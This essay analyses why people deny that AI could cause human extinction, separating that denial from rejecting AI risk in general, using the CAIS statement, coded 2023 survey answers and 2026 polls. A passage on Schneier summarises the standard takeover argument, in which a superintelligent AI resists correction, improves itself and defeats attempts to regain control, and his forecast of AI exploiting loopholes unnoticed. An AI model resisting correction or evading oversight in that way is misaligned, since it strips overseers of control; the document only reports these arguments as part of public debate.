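# Why people reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and how that differs from rejecting AI risk in general

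## What exactly does someone deny when they say AI will not cause extinction?

To say that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction is to say that AI systems, or people using them, might cause the death of every human being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and several of the scientists who developed modern AI now share the worry. Many people reject the claim. Some think AI poses no serious danger. Others expect it to do a great deal of damage, through weapons, surveillance or lost jobs, and deny only that it could kill everyone. Survey researchers who sort written answers into themes have labelled this denial "not extinction", and it is easy to mistake for the view that AI is harmless.

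Much of the public argument goes back to one sentence, published in May 2023 as the *Statement on AI Risk* by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short preamble explained that people were already discussing a "broad spectrum" of AI risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems and also called for action on the harms AI already causes.

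Anyone who agrees with the CAIS statement accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that it can be compared with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date, so people who disagree with it may be denying different things.

The simplest claim is that extinction will not happen. Carl Franzen, a technology journalist at VentureBeat, makes roughly this claim in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. If he is wrong, he adds, people would have other, friendlier AIs to fight back with.

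A person may object to the timing instead. Someone who thinks the danger is a century away denies that it is urgent, not that AI could cause extinction. This view hardly contradicts the 2023 CAIS statement, which gave no timeline, but it directly contradicts more recent warnings that do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

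Another objection is that other problems, such as climate change, matter more. A person can rank problems this way and still believe that AI might well kill everyone.

People can also object to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, partly because "alongside" is vague. It could mean that the risks are equally important, that they are in roughly the same class, or only that AI belongs somewhere on the list. Most people who object to the comparison presumably think AI is the lesser threat, but anyone who literally believes Coxon's claim that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" has reason to find the CAIS wording too weak.

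The science writer Philip Ball has an objection that fits none of these. In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities" but about framing. He says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and journalists have failed to ask why its employees should count as experts on the fate of humanity. If he is right, the public should give the industry's warnings less weight. But the warnings could still be true, since people with a distorted view of their own importance can be correct about a danger. Ball would therefore need another argument to support the claim in his title that AI won't kill us all.

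In practice, people give several grounds at once. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that it draws attention away from things that matter now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her among the prominent critics. Someone who disagreed with her first remark, about the odds of extinction, could still agree with her second, about where attention should go.

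### The terms

Extinction means the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99 percent of the world's eight billion people would not be extinction, because eighty million would survive.

Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names two such outcomes besides extinction. In one, civilisation collapses and the survivors permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable future. In the other, which the paper calls permanent disempowerment, people go on living, possibly in prosperity, but never regain real influence over where civilisation is heading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

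A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, that leaves survivors who may recover. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, counting everyone a disaster affects, not only those it kills. Their historical examples, both of which humanity recovered from, are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million people.

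Disempowerment means that humans lose control over their collective future while still alive. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain that control against human wishes, whether or not people survive.

Existential risk includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, but not a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. An AI takeover could end in extinction, but it need not kill everyone. Extinction could also happen without a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues describe one way, in which malicious people use AI to design pathogens deadlier than any in nature. Disempowerment does not require a takeover either, because people might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this process as a danger in its own right.

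An argument against takeover, even a very good one, therefore does not by itself show that AI will not cause extinction. A person can also reject the extinction claim and still accept existential risk, for example by expecting AI to leave humanity alive but permanently powerless.

Writers on both sides blur these terms. Swoboda and colleagues found that Bengio, in a 2023 article, appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on such risks, moved between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". They propose using "existential risk" primarily for extinction, because the current debate is mostly about extinction. Someone who denies existential risk from AI in this narrow sense denies only extinction, while denying it in the broad sense also means ruling out permanent collapse and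 permanent disempowerment, which requires much more argument.

The same trouble affects estimates of "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at between 10 and 25 percent, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is for a different event, the death of all humans within a decade.

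### Denying one harm and denying all of them

Anyone who thinks AI poses no serious danger must also think it will not cause extinction, but a person can believe that AI will not kill everyone and still expect it to help somebody start a war.

Extinction takes much more to bring about than lesser harm does. Sienicki and Sienicki break one route to it into five steps: AI sets off a hazardous process with real consequences, the damage spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for an early one is not evidence for the whole chain. Somebody who rejects extinction can accept every step up to and including the catastrophe and reject only the last. Denying all AI risk requires rejecting a step at or near the beginning.

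With two questions and two answers to each, there are four positions:

| Could AI cause extinction? | Could AI do other serious harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dan Hendrycks, director of CAIS, who in 2023 urged governments to confront misinformation now and a possible threat to human existence later |
| Yes | No | Someone who thinks today's chatbots are harmless toys but expects a future superintelligence to kill everyone |
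| No | Yes | Franzen, who worries far more about people using AI to hurt and kill one another |
| No | No | Someone who thinks AI is a program that does as it is told and gives nobody cause for worry |

The combination in the second row is coherent but hard to sustain, because a system able to kill everyone could presumably also do many kinds of lesser harm. People often confuse the bottom two rows. When a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop", the remark by itself placed the official in one of those rows but didn't show which. A survey that covers only extinction can't distinguish between them either.

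Written answers pose the opposite problem, since people rarely spell out what their opinions imply. Anyone who means the remark "AI is nothing to worry about" must also believe that AI will not cause extinction. But Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* would not have coded the remark as "not extinction", because the remark does not mention extinction.

### Impossible, very unlikely, not worth prioritising

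"AI won't wipe us out" can express at least three beliefs, and in conversation people slide between them without noticing.

The claim that AI cannot cause human extinction is very strong. It has to rule out, for all future systems, every way this could happen, including deliberate attack by a machine, accidents, and people using AI as a weapon.

Someone who calls human extinction from AI very unlikely still gives it a probability above zero. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a prominent sceptic, says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", an event that governments spend heavily to prevent.

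Franzen's article shows how easily a strong denial can be confused with a weaker one. His title suggests that there is nothing to fear. His main argument is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would not exterminate people deliberately, which, if sound, does not address accidents or human misuse. He concludes that the species is not nearly as imperilled as the worst fears suggest, a claim about degree that is much easier to defend than the title.

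"Not worth prioritising" is a judgement about what to do, and it can't be decided from the probability alone. Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction very unlikely, but with eight billion people alive, that would mean eight million expected deaths, before counting future generations. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely needs a further premise to conclude that it is not worth prioritising, for example that nothing useful can be done about the risk, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

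One such premise is that the probabilities are worthless. Hinton puts the figure at between 10 and 20 percent, yet he told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". That is a fair reason to distrust the multiplication, but it does not help the sceptic much, since a guess of one in a million is no better founded than one in ten.

The word "will" also causes confusion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent could truthfully say that AI will probably not cause extinction, but most people would still consider that person alarmed.

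### Bruce Schneier's signature

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the CAIS statement. Two days after its release, he wrote in his blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

He had not changed his mind in the meantime. He had read the statement as a comparison. He thought pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI all belonged "in the same bucket", and that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a low bar. He was surprised that the headlines were all about extinction. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and not to the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

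The wording leaves some room for Schneier's reading. The signatories described pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks", which need not mean risks of extinction, so a person who thinks of AI, pandemics and nuclear war as potential catastrophes can accept the sentence. Schneier accepted the comparison and the call for action but rejected the premise that AI could end the species, although anyone counting signatures would have assumed he believed it.

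His blunt sentence makes his denial look clearer than it is. In the same post he agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that most signatories probably thought runaway AI "a way off yet" and that more urgent harms, such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, deserved more weight. He also quoted his own 2018 book, in which he expected to see any new security risks coming long before they arrived. These points about timing and priority are compatible with a real risk of extinction in the more distant future, so he may have meant partly that AI does not pose that risk yet.

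He never doubted that AI could cause other harms. In the 2023 post, he plainly stated that people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, because such systems act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can expose every system of the same type at once. In 2025 he endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states the claim he had rejected. He praised the book as a sober account of "the very real risks of AI" and recommended its arguments to "both skeptics and believers", but did not say he agreed with them.

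In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) predicts that AI systems will find and exploit loopholes in tax codes, financial rules and political systems, sometimes on their own and without anyone noticing, and he warns that "we're not ready for it". He uses the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved, to explain that people never specify a goal completely and that a machine without their sense of context will follow it literally. Swoboda and colleagues use the same story, which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as the first step in the standard argument that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The later steps are that the system would resist correction, improve itself far beyond human ability and defeat every attempt to regain control. A person can accept that AI will follow incomplete goals literally, and be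 deeply alarmed by it, without accepting any of these later steps.

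## What reasons do people give in their own words?

Bruce Schneier agreed with the CAIS statement but still denied that AI could cause human extinction. Disagreement with the statement can be just as hard to interpret, because the statement makes several claims and a "disagree" answer doesn't show which one the person objected to. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people for their reasons, and it published the results that August in a study by David Moss and Willem Sleegers. The label "not extinction" comes from that study.

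Rethink Priorities had already polled Americans on the statement, and about a quarter disagreed. For the follow-up, it used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,101 US adults who had not answered any of its earlier surveys about AI. Participants read the statement, marked how far they agreed, and then briefly explained in their own words why they had agreed, disagreed or done neither. Of these, 342 people, or about 31 percent, disagreed.

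Lance Bush coded those 342 answers, sorting them into themes. Moss then reviewed the results and coded the answers again. They coded what people had written, not what it might imply. They did not formally code anyone else's comments, but people who agreed with the statement often just repeated that AI was risky, and people in the middle tended to say they didn't know enough.

Coders could give an answer more than one code, so the shares below add up to 107 percent. For example, one respondent who called takeover scenarios "massively exaggerated" argued both that AI would need a physical presence and that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does". That answer counts under both "not physical" and "control". With only one code per answer, the coders would have had to decide which reason mattered more to the respondent, and short comments seldom make that clear.

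| Theme | What the person says | Share of the 342 | Number of people (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more than AI | 36% | 123 |
| Not extinction | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat now, though it might become one | 21.6% | 74 |
| Control | Humans will always control AI, or will regulate it | 8.8% | 30 |
| Benefits | AI will do a lot of good | 8.8% | 30 |
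| Not capable | AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm | 5% | 17 |
| Science fiction | The fear belongs in films | 2.9% | 10 |
| Not physical | AI has no body to do harm with | 0.6% | 2 |

More than a third of the people who disagreed with the statement said that other problems matter more. Many objected to its comparison of AI with dangers such as nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. One of them predicted that the changing environment "will make us extinct way way sooner" than AI could, which does not rule out extinction from AI. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who object to the comparison might still support action to reduce the risk from AI.

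The statement's wording also partly explains the 36 percent. If it had said only that AI might cause extinction, people would not have been comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear wars, and the most common reason might have been a flat denial that AI could cause extinction.

"Not extinction" appeared in six more answers than "not yet", but their order means little. Even in a random sample of 342 people, the 23.4 percent share for "not extinction" would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The two themes are also hard to separate. One person who did not expect an extinction-level threat "within the next century" was coded as "not yet", although the answer could also be read as a denial of extinction with a time limit. Only about five people received both codes. Together, the themes cover roughly 149 people, or 43.5 percent of those who disagreed.

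### Why 23.4 percent is not the share of Americans who reject extinction

The 23.4 percent is a share of the 342 participants who disagreed with the statement. That is about 80 people, or about 7 percent of all 1,101 participants.

The 7 percent figure also isn't the share of Americans who reject the extinction claim, because it covers only 342 participants. The other 759 agreed with the statement, took no side or had no opinion, and nobody coded their comments. Some of them may hold Schneier's view. Among the 342, the coders counted only people who explicitly wrote that they reject the claim. Someone who finds the whole idea absurd might write only that climate change is worse, so 7 percent is a minimum for this group, and probably a low one.

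These answers can't represent the country. Rethink Priorities did not weight them to match the US population, and half the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement were 30 or younger. To find out how many Americans reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction, a pollster has to ask a representative sample about it directly, including people who would have agreed with the statement.

The study also contains less explanation of the denial than the denial's high rank in the table suggests. Rethink Priorities admitted that the bare assertion that AI will not cause extinction "may not seem very informative". Among the people who added a reason, about five said that AI was not capable enough, about five said that it was not a threat yet, and an unstated number mentioned human control or science fiction.

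Only five people said both that AI will never cause extinction and "not yet", whereas about 17 would have done so by chance if the two themes were unrelated. People seem to have used them as alternatives, which makes sense, since anyone who thinks AI will never cause extinction has no need to add that it won't do so soon. The most common pair was "other priorities" with "not yet", in about 27 answers. Chance would predict the same number, but it is high for such short comments, most of which had room for only one reason. Several people combined the two, arguing that nuclear war or climate change deserved attention first because it was closer.

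### People who deny extinction and name other harms

Some of the eighty clearly did not think AI was safe. One saw no risk of extinction but wanted AI "carefully used and monitored" to prevent bad effects. Another called the extinction risk overblown and saw "much more danger from governments around the world" that use the technology on their own people. A third agreed that AI was an issue because it was "a tool that can be used for harm", but ruled out physical harm as well as extinction, which is a broader denial than the label suggests.

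Rethink Priorities reported that "a number of" comments took this view but did not count them, so they could be anything from a handful to most of the eighty. Respondents who mentioned no other harms did not necessarily reject AI risk in general. The survey asked them to explain their response to a sentence about extinction, which gave them little reason to bring up deepfakes or unemployment.

A count within the "not extinction" group would have missed some respondents who accept other harms from AI, because they appear under other themes. One person under "not yet" thought AI too primitive to worry about, but added that it was "not without potential harms" and cited the controversy over Replika, a companion chatbot. Another, under "not capable", saw no danger from free-thinking machines but wanted measures against humans who use AI for fraud. A third, under "benefits", granted that AI has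 "damaging power" and needs control "like nuclear weapons". None of them wrote that AI would not cause extinction, so they did not receive the "not extinction" code, but each might well have said so if asked.

### Which reasons would also dismiss other AI dangers

"Not extinction" is the only theme that applies to extinction alone. The other reasons, if correct, also count against lesser dangers, some much more broadly than others.

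The "control" and "not capable" reasons concern machines that act on their own. One respondent wrote, "It will only do as programed", and another thought AI had no reason to take over because it feels no emotion. If they are right, AI will not seize power, so a person who accepts their argument should also stop worrying about a takeover that leaves everyone alive. But neither reason addresses human misuse, because a machine that always follows instructions will also follow those of a fraudster or a dictator. The respondent who feared governments more than rogue AI could fully accept the "control" argument and still fear governments just as much.

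In a few of the "control" answers, people expected regulators or developers to keep AI in check, rather than claiming that AI must obey. This is a prediction about institutions, and it applies equally to all of AI's dangers, including misuse. It also assumes that there is something to regulate, so it is an odd reason to call the risk a low priority.

The two people who said that AI is not physical could dismiss a robot uprising for that reason, but not scams, false news or hacking, which don't require a body. Dismissing AI risk as science fiction has the same limit. One respondent said, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", an objection that applies much better to killer machines than to job losses.

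People who answer "not yet" dismiss, for now, every danger that would require more capable AI than exists today, including extinction and takeover. Their answer doesn't rule out harm that current systems already cause, and they have to reconsider it as the technology improves.

The people who mentioned benefits held different views. One wanted AI under strict control, one disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach", and one thought AI might improve humanity's chances of survival. The argument that AI's benefits will outweigh its harms is stronger for ordinary harms than for extinction. New medicines can make up for lost jobs, at least in the aggregate, but they can't make up for extinction because nobody would be left to use them. The benefits are a reason not to worry about extinction only if a person also believes that extinction is very unlikely, or that AI will prevent other disasters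 that are more likely.

People who cite "other priorities" can still think AI risk is serious but consider other problems more pressing. Taken literally, none of the eight reasons amounts to a general denial of AI risk. The claims about control, capability and timing may still be wrong, and Rethink Priorities suspected that many of the "control" answers rested on misunderstandings of how AI works.

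### Younger and older disagreers

Rethink Priorities also split the disagreers at their median age of 30. Among the older half, which includes many people in their thirties, 28.4 percent denied that AI would cause extinction, compared with 19.1 percent of the younger half. The younger half cited "other priorities" more often, at 43.3 percent compared with 27.8 percent of the older half.

The age difference on extinction is weak evidence. Its p-value was .048, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twenty if age had no effect. The researchers were exploring rather than testing a prediction, and they compared several kinds of answer across several groups. Comparing eight themes by age alone would produce at least one p-value below .05 by chance about a third of the time. The usual correction for eight comparisons lowers the threshold to about .006. The difference on "other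 priorities" (p = .0027) meets that threshold, but the difference on extinction does not.

The two differences between younger and older people may also be only one, because a one-sentence answer leaves little room for a second reason. A young person who writes about climate change might not mention that AI won't kill everybody, even if they believe it as much as an older person who does write it.

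### Stated reasons and real ones

These answers show why people disagree only if people know their reasons and wrote them down. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers may be post hoc rationalisations, explanations that people construct for a reaction they already had. Someone might disagree because they dislike the tone of the warnings or because their friends disagree, but give a sensible reason about nuclear war when asked to explain. The survey asked everyone for an explanation, including people who had probably never thought about the subject before.

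A person's opinion may not depend on the reason they give, even if the reason is sincere. Rethink Priorities called such judgements "over-determined", meaning that the person has several sufficient grounds and mentions one. For example, someone who wrote that AI has no body may accept that a computer virus doesn't need one, but still disagree because people can always switch AI off. The share of people who mention a reason is therefore a poor guide to how many would change their minds if someone refuted it. To learn that, researchers would have to present the refutation and ask again. Rethink Priorities recommended such experiments, along with interviews that allow follow-up questions.

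Short answers also leave out steps. The researchers were struck by how many people went straight from observing that AI can't cause extinction today to concluding that nobody needs to worry about it now. The argument needs at least two more premises, that AI won't become capable of it soon and that people would have time to respond if it did. The respondents may well believe both, even though they didn't say so.

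Experts also leave parts of their arguments unstated, even in long interviews. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several AI models to extract arguments about AI's risks and effects from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. It broke each argument into its premises and added any that the argument needed but the speaker had not stated. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 percent rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out value judgements most often, in about two cases out of five, perhaps because they thought them obvious. If people talking for hours omit this much, a survey comment of one or two sentences probably omits most of the argument.

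The guests who were optimistic about existential risk gave some of the same reasons as the Prolific respondents, in more technical language. Ten of them saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a version of "not yet". Others argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to do harm, because people design it and it did not evolve. Similarly, the respondents under "not capable" said that a machine without emotions has no motive. This similarity is some evidence that the public's answers are not just noise, but it does not show whether these are anyone's real reasons. Koçak and colleagues do not claim to have identified their speakers' real reasons either, since they analysed what people said, which may not match how they came to think it.

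The answers also date from 2023. One respondent cited Siri's failure to take dictation as a sign that dangerous AI was far off. Another thought AI might become a concern "in a few years", but that for now it was only rewriting information. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems have since shown enough ability to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and increasingly act as autonomous agents. People who said "not yet" in 2023 may have dropped the objection by now, or they may have kept it and decided that AI would have to be even more capable before they would worry.

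### Surveys since 2023

No later study through 2026 appears to have coded the public's reasons for rejecting the extinction claim, though several came close.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) describes the closest survey, of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. In it, 57 percent rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and 6 percent rated them as low or very low. Pew then asked half the sample for the main reason behind a high or low rating. Only 119 people in that half had given a low rating, which Pew judged too few to analyse.

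A bigger group would not have filled the gap, because Pew sorted people by their view of AI risk as a whole. Someone who rejects extinction but fears mass surveillance would presumably have rated the risks high and then explained that rating. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the full results for 1,515 people who rated the risks high. Of these, 9 percent gave AI taking over as their main reason, 8 percent gave a lack of control over AI, and 27 percent said that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Some of that 27 percent may also expect AI to kill everyone and others may think the idea ridiculous, but the results can't show how many hold each view because people were asked for only one main reason.

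*Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a survey by the polling firm Civiqs, asked Americans in what ways they thought AI was unsafe and sorted each answer by the concern the person expressed most strongly. Eight percent mainly feared that AI would become autonomous, a category Civiqs also called the "Terminator scenario". Civiqs excluded the small number who said that AI was not unsafe, along with those who were confused or unsure.

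Two surveys at Harvard reused the CAIS statement, but neither asked people to explain in their own words why they disagreed with it. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) put the statement to students, but its free-response question asked about their biggest concerns, and nine answers fell under "extinction". Only about 40 percent of the 273 students agreed with the statement, so the survey could have collected reasons from many who didn't. Kestin and Soares gave the statement to the audience of a public talk in March 2026, with multiple-choice answers only. An open question would have yielded few reasons for disagreement there, since 93 percent of the people they tracked already agreed before the talk.

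Researchers have studied specialists' reasons more closely than the public's. Besides the podcast study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey on why AI experts disagree about existential risk. It found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They still know far more about the technology than most people, so their reasons may not tell us much about those of someone who first read the CAIS statement on Prolific.

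Cost partly explains this gap in the research. In 2024 Rethink Priorities considered adding an open question about existential risks to its large national survey, but decided that reading and coding the comments would take too long and cost too much. Instead, it ran a separate survey to learn which risks people think of unprompted. AI models have since made this work much cheaper. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic had its model, Claude, interview 80,508 of the company's users in December 2025 and then code their answers, allowing several codes for each person's worries. The most common worry, at 26.7 percent, was that AI is unreliable. Claude asked people what they feared from AI and could adapt its follow-up questions to their answers, but the project wasn't designed to find out why people dismiss the fear of extinction.

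## How many people reject extinction but accept other harms?

The comments that Rethink Priorities coded in 2023 show that some Americans deny that AI will cause extinction but still want it monitored, though they don't show how many. In 2026, several pollsters asked representative samples about both views. None appears to have published a table combining the two, but their separate totals set a minimum. In September 2026, at least 16 percent of American adults were unconcerned about AI threatening human survival but still thought it important to establish guardrails for AI.

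### The polls of September 2026

The survey took place in an unusual month. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Dario Amodei then published a long essay calling on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it.

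The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great a risk there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk, 26 percent a moderate one, 15 percent a very small one and 7 percent none. Most of the remaining 15 percent or so presumably didn't know.

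Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned, and another 25 percent were "not so concerned" (14 percent) or "not concerned at all" (11 percent). In the same poll, 91 percent thought it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems.

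Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33 percent chose AI agents, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI. The question doesn't quite support that, because it measures how many people chose each answer, not how much more one threat worried them, and even people terrified of both had to pick one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports another September poll, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, so the group with that worry is certainly larger than the 33 percent who chose AI agents.

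The 52 percent figure also doesn't measure how many people reject the claim that AI could cause extinction. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a plague is worried about human misuse, and may expect the plague to kill everyone.

The September warnings probably do not explain the high level of concern about AI. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. In September, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. Many people did take the warnings seriously. In Public First's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The warnings might still have raised fear of extinction without changing views of AI at work or at school.

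### Working out the overlap

Imagine 100 adults who answer exactly as Quinnipiac's sample did. Twenty-five are unconcerned about human survival. Ninety-one call guardrails important, so nine do not. Even if all nine of those belong to the unconcerned group, that group still has 16 members left, and each of them must have called guardrails important. In general, when two shares of the same sample add up to more than 100 percent, the excess is the smallest possible overlap:

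25 + 91 − 100 = 16

So at least 16 percent of adults held both views, which is 64 percent of those unconcerned about survival. Rounding in the published figures could move the 16 percent figure by about a point either way.

The largest possible overlap is 25 percent, if every unconcerned person wanted guardrails. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 23 percent. People who don't fear for human survival are probably less likely than others to want guardrails, so the real figure is probably between 16 and 23 percent.

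The minimum overlap shrinks as the second question gets more demanding. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's sample supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them somewhat, so the overlap must be at least 11 percent. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81 percent thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, which puts the minimum at 6 percent. For the 74 percent who called guardrails "very important", the two percentages add up to 99, so there may be no overlap. The real overlap might be large in all of these cases, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

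Wanting guardrails is an indirect sign that someone accepts other harms. The polling firm YouGov asked about harms directly in two surveys between February and April 2026. The first covered 2,177 adult citizens from 18 February to 1 March, and YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) gives the full results. Forty-five percent were not concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 84 percent were concerned about the effects of technology on misinformation. At least 29 percent of adults were therefore in both groups, again about two thirds of those unconcerned about extinction.

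That survey was about technology in general, though, so a respondent could have had nuclear weapons in mind for the first question and social media for the second. A month later, YouGov asked 1,099 people specifically about AI. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 38 percent were not concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, 45 percent were concerned and 18 percent were not sure. The survey also listed 15 other possible results of AI, and concern was highest for misleading deepfakes and the erosion of personal privacy, at 81 percent each.

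| Poll | Unconcerned about human survival | Other view | Smallest possible overlap | As a share of the unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 25% | 91% call AI guardrails important | 16% | 64% |
| YouGov, February to March 2026 (any technology) | 45% | 84% concerned about misinformation | 29% | 64% |
| YouGov, March to April 2026 (AI) | 38% | 81% concerned about deepfakes | 19% | 50% |
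| Same poll | 38% | 76% concerned about AI replacing jobs | 14% | 37% |
| Same poll | 38% | 72% concerned about harmful weapons | 10% | 26% |

Another reason the YouGov figures are approximate is that YouGov asked each person about only some of the harms, to keep the surveys short. It randomly selected 10 of the 15 harms for each person in the AI survey, and 15 of the 25 in the technology survey. The calculation assumes that the people who got a given question resemble those who didn't. Random selection makes that a fair assumption but adds some sampling error.

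Each row also covers only one harm. Someone who is unconcerned about deepfakes may worry about unemployment, so the share of people who are unconcerned about extinction but concerned about at least one other harm must be at least as large as the highest share in any single row, and is probably a good deal larger.

People who have worked in the technology industry show the same pattern. YouGov reports that in the general survey, 51 percent of them were not concerned about a technology ending the human race, while 86 percent were concerned about misinformation. So at least 37 percent held both views, or nearly three quarters of those unconcerned about extinction. This figure is less precise than the others because people with technology experience made up only about a sixth of the sample.

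### How few people deny everything

A person who denies that AI poses any serious danger should be unconcerned about every harm listed in YouGov's AI survey, so general deniers can't outnumber the people who are unconcerned about any one harm. The lowest unconcerned share was 7 percent, for both deepfakes and privacy, compared with 15 percent for harmful weapons. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey suggests a group of about the same size, with 6 percent rating the risks of AI for society as low or very low.

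Of the 38 percent of respondents who weren't concerned about AI ending the human race, fewer than one in five (at most 7 percent of all respondents) could have been general deniers. The rest were either concerned about deepfakes or not sure about them. This result is more informative than the 50 percent in the table because it separates people who dismiss a harm from those who are unsure, who made up 12 percent of the people asked about deepfakes.

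Only 2 percent volunteered "no harm" in Quinnipiac's poll, an even smaller share. But that figure is a poor measure of how many people reject AI risk in general, because the question offered two kinds of harm and did not list "no harm" as an option.

This reasoning doesn't work for the strictest version of the objection, that AI causing extinction is impossible. In Public First's poll, only 7 percent saw no risk of AI destroying humanity. If as many as 7 percent of the public reject AI risk in general, the two groups could be the same people, and the poll might include no one who thought extinction impossible but still feared other harms from AI. The comments from 2023 show that such people exist, but we can't work out how many there are from these polls.

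### What an unconcerned answer means

Being "not concerned" about an outcome often doesn't mean believing it won't happen, but the calculation treats the two as the same. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were at least somewhat concerned about it. At least 20 percent must therefore have thought it likely without saying they were even somewhat concerned. They may have considered it far off, beyond anyone's control, or even welcome.

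Some people presumably feel the same way about AI. A fatalist who expects machines to replace humanity and has made peace with the idea would count among Quinnipiac's 25 percent, despite believing the opposite of the "not extinction" objection. The 2023 poll's figures for AI were close, at 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the same people gave both answers.

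The second half of the calculation has a similar weakness. A person can want guardrails to stop students from cheating, or out of general caution about anything new. Someone can be somewhat concerned about deepfakes and still think AI will be no more than a nuisance. The polls show that most people who are unconcerned about extinction are uneasy about something else, but they don't show whether those people consider it a serious danger, as Schneier and Franzen do.

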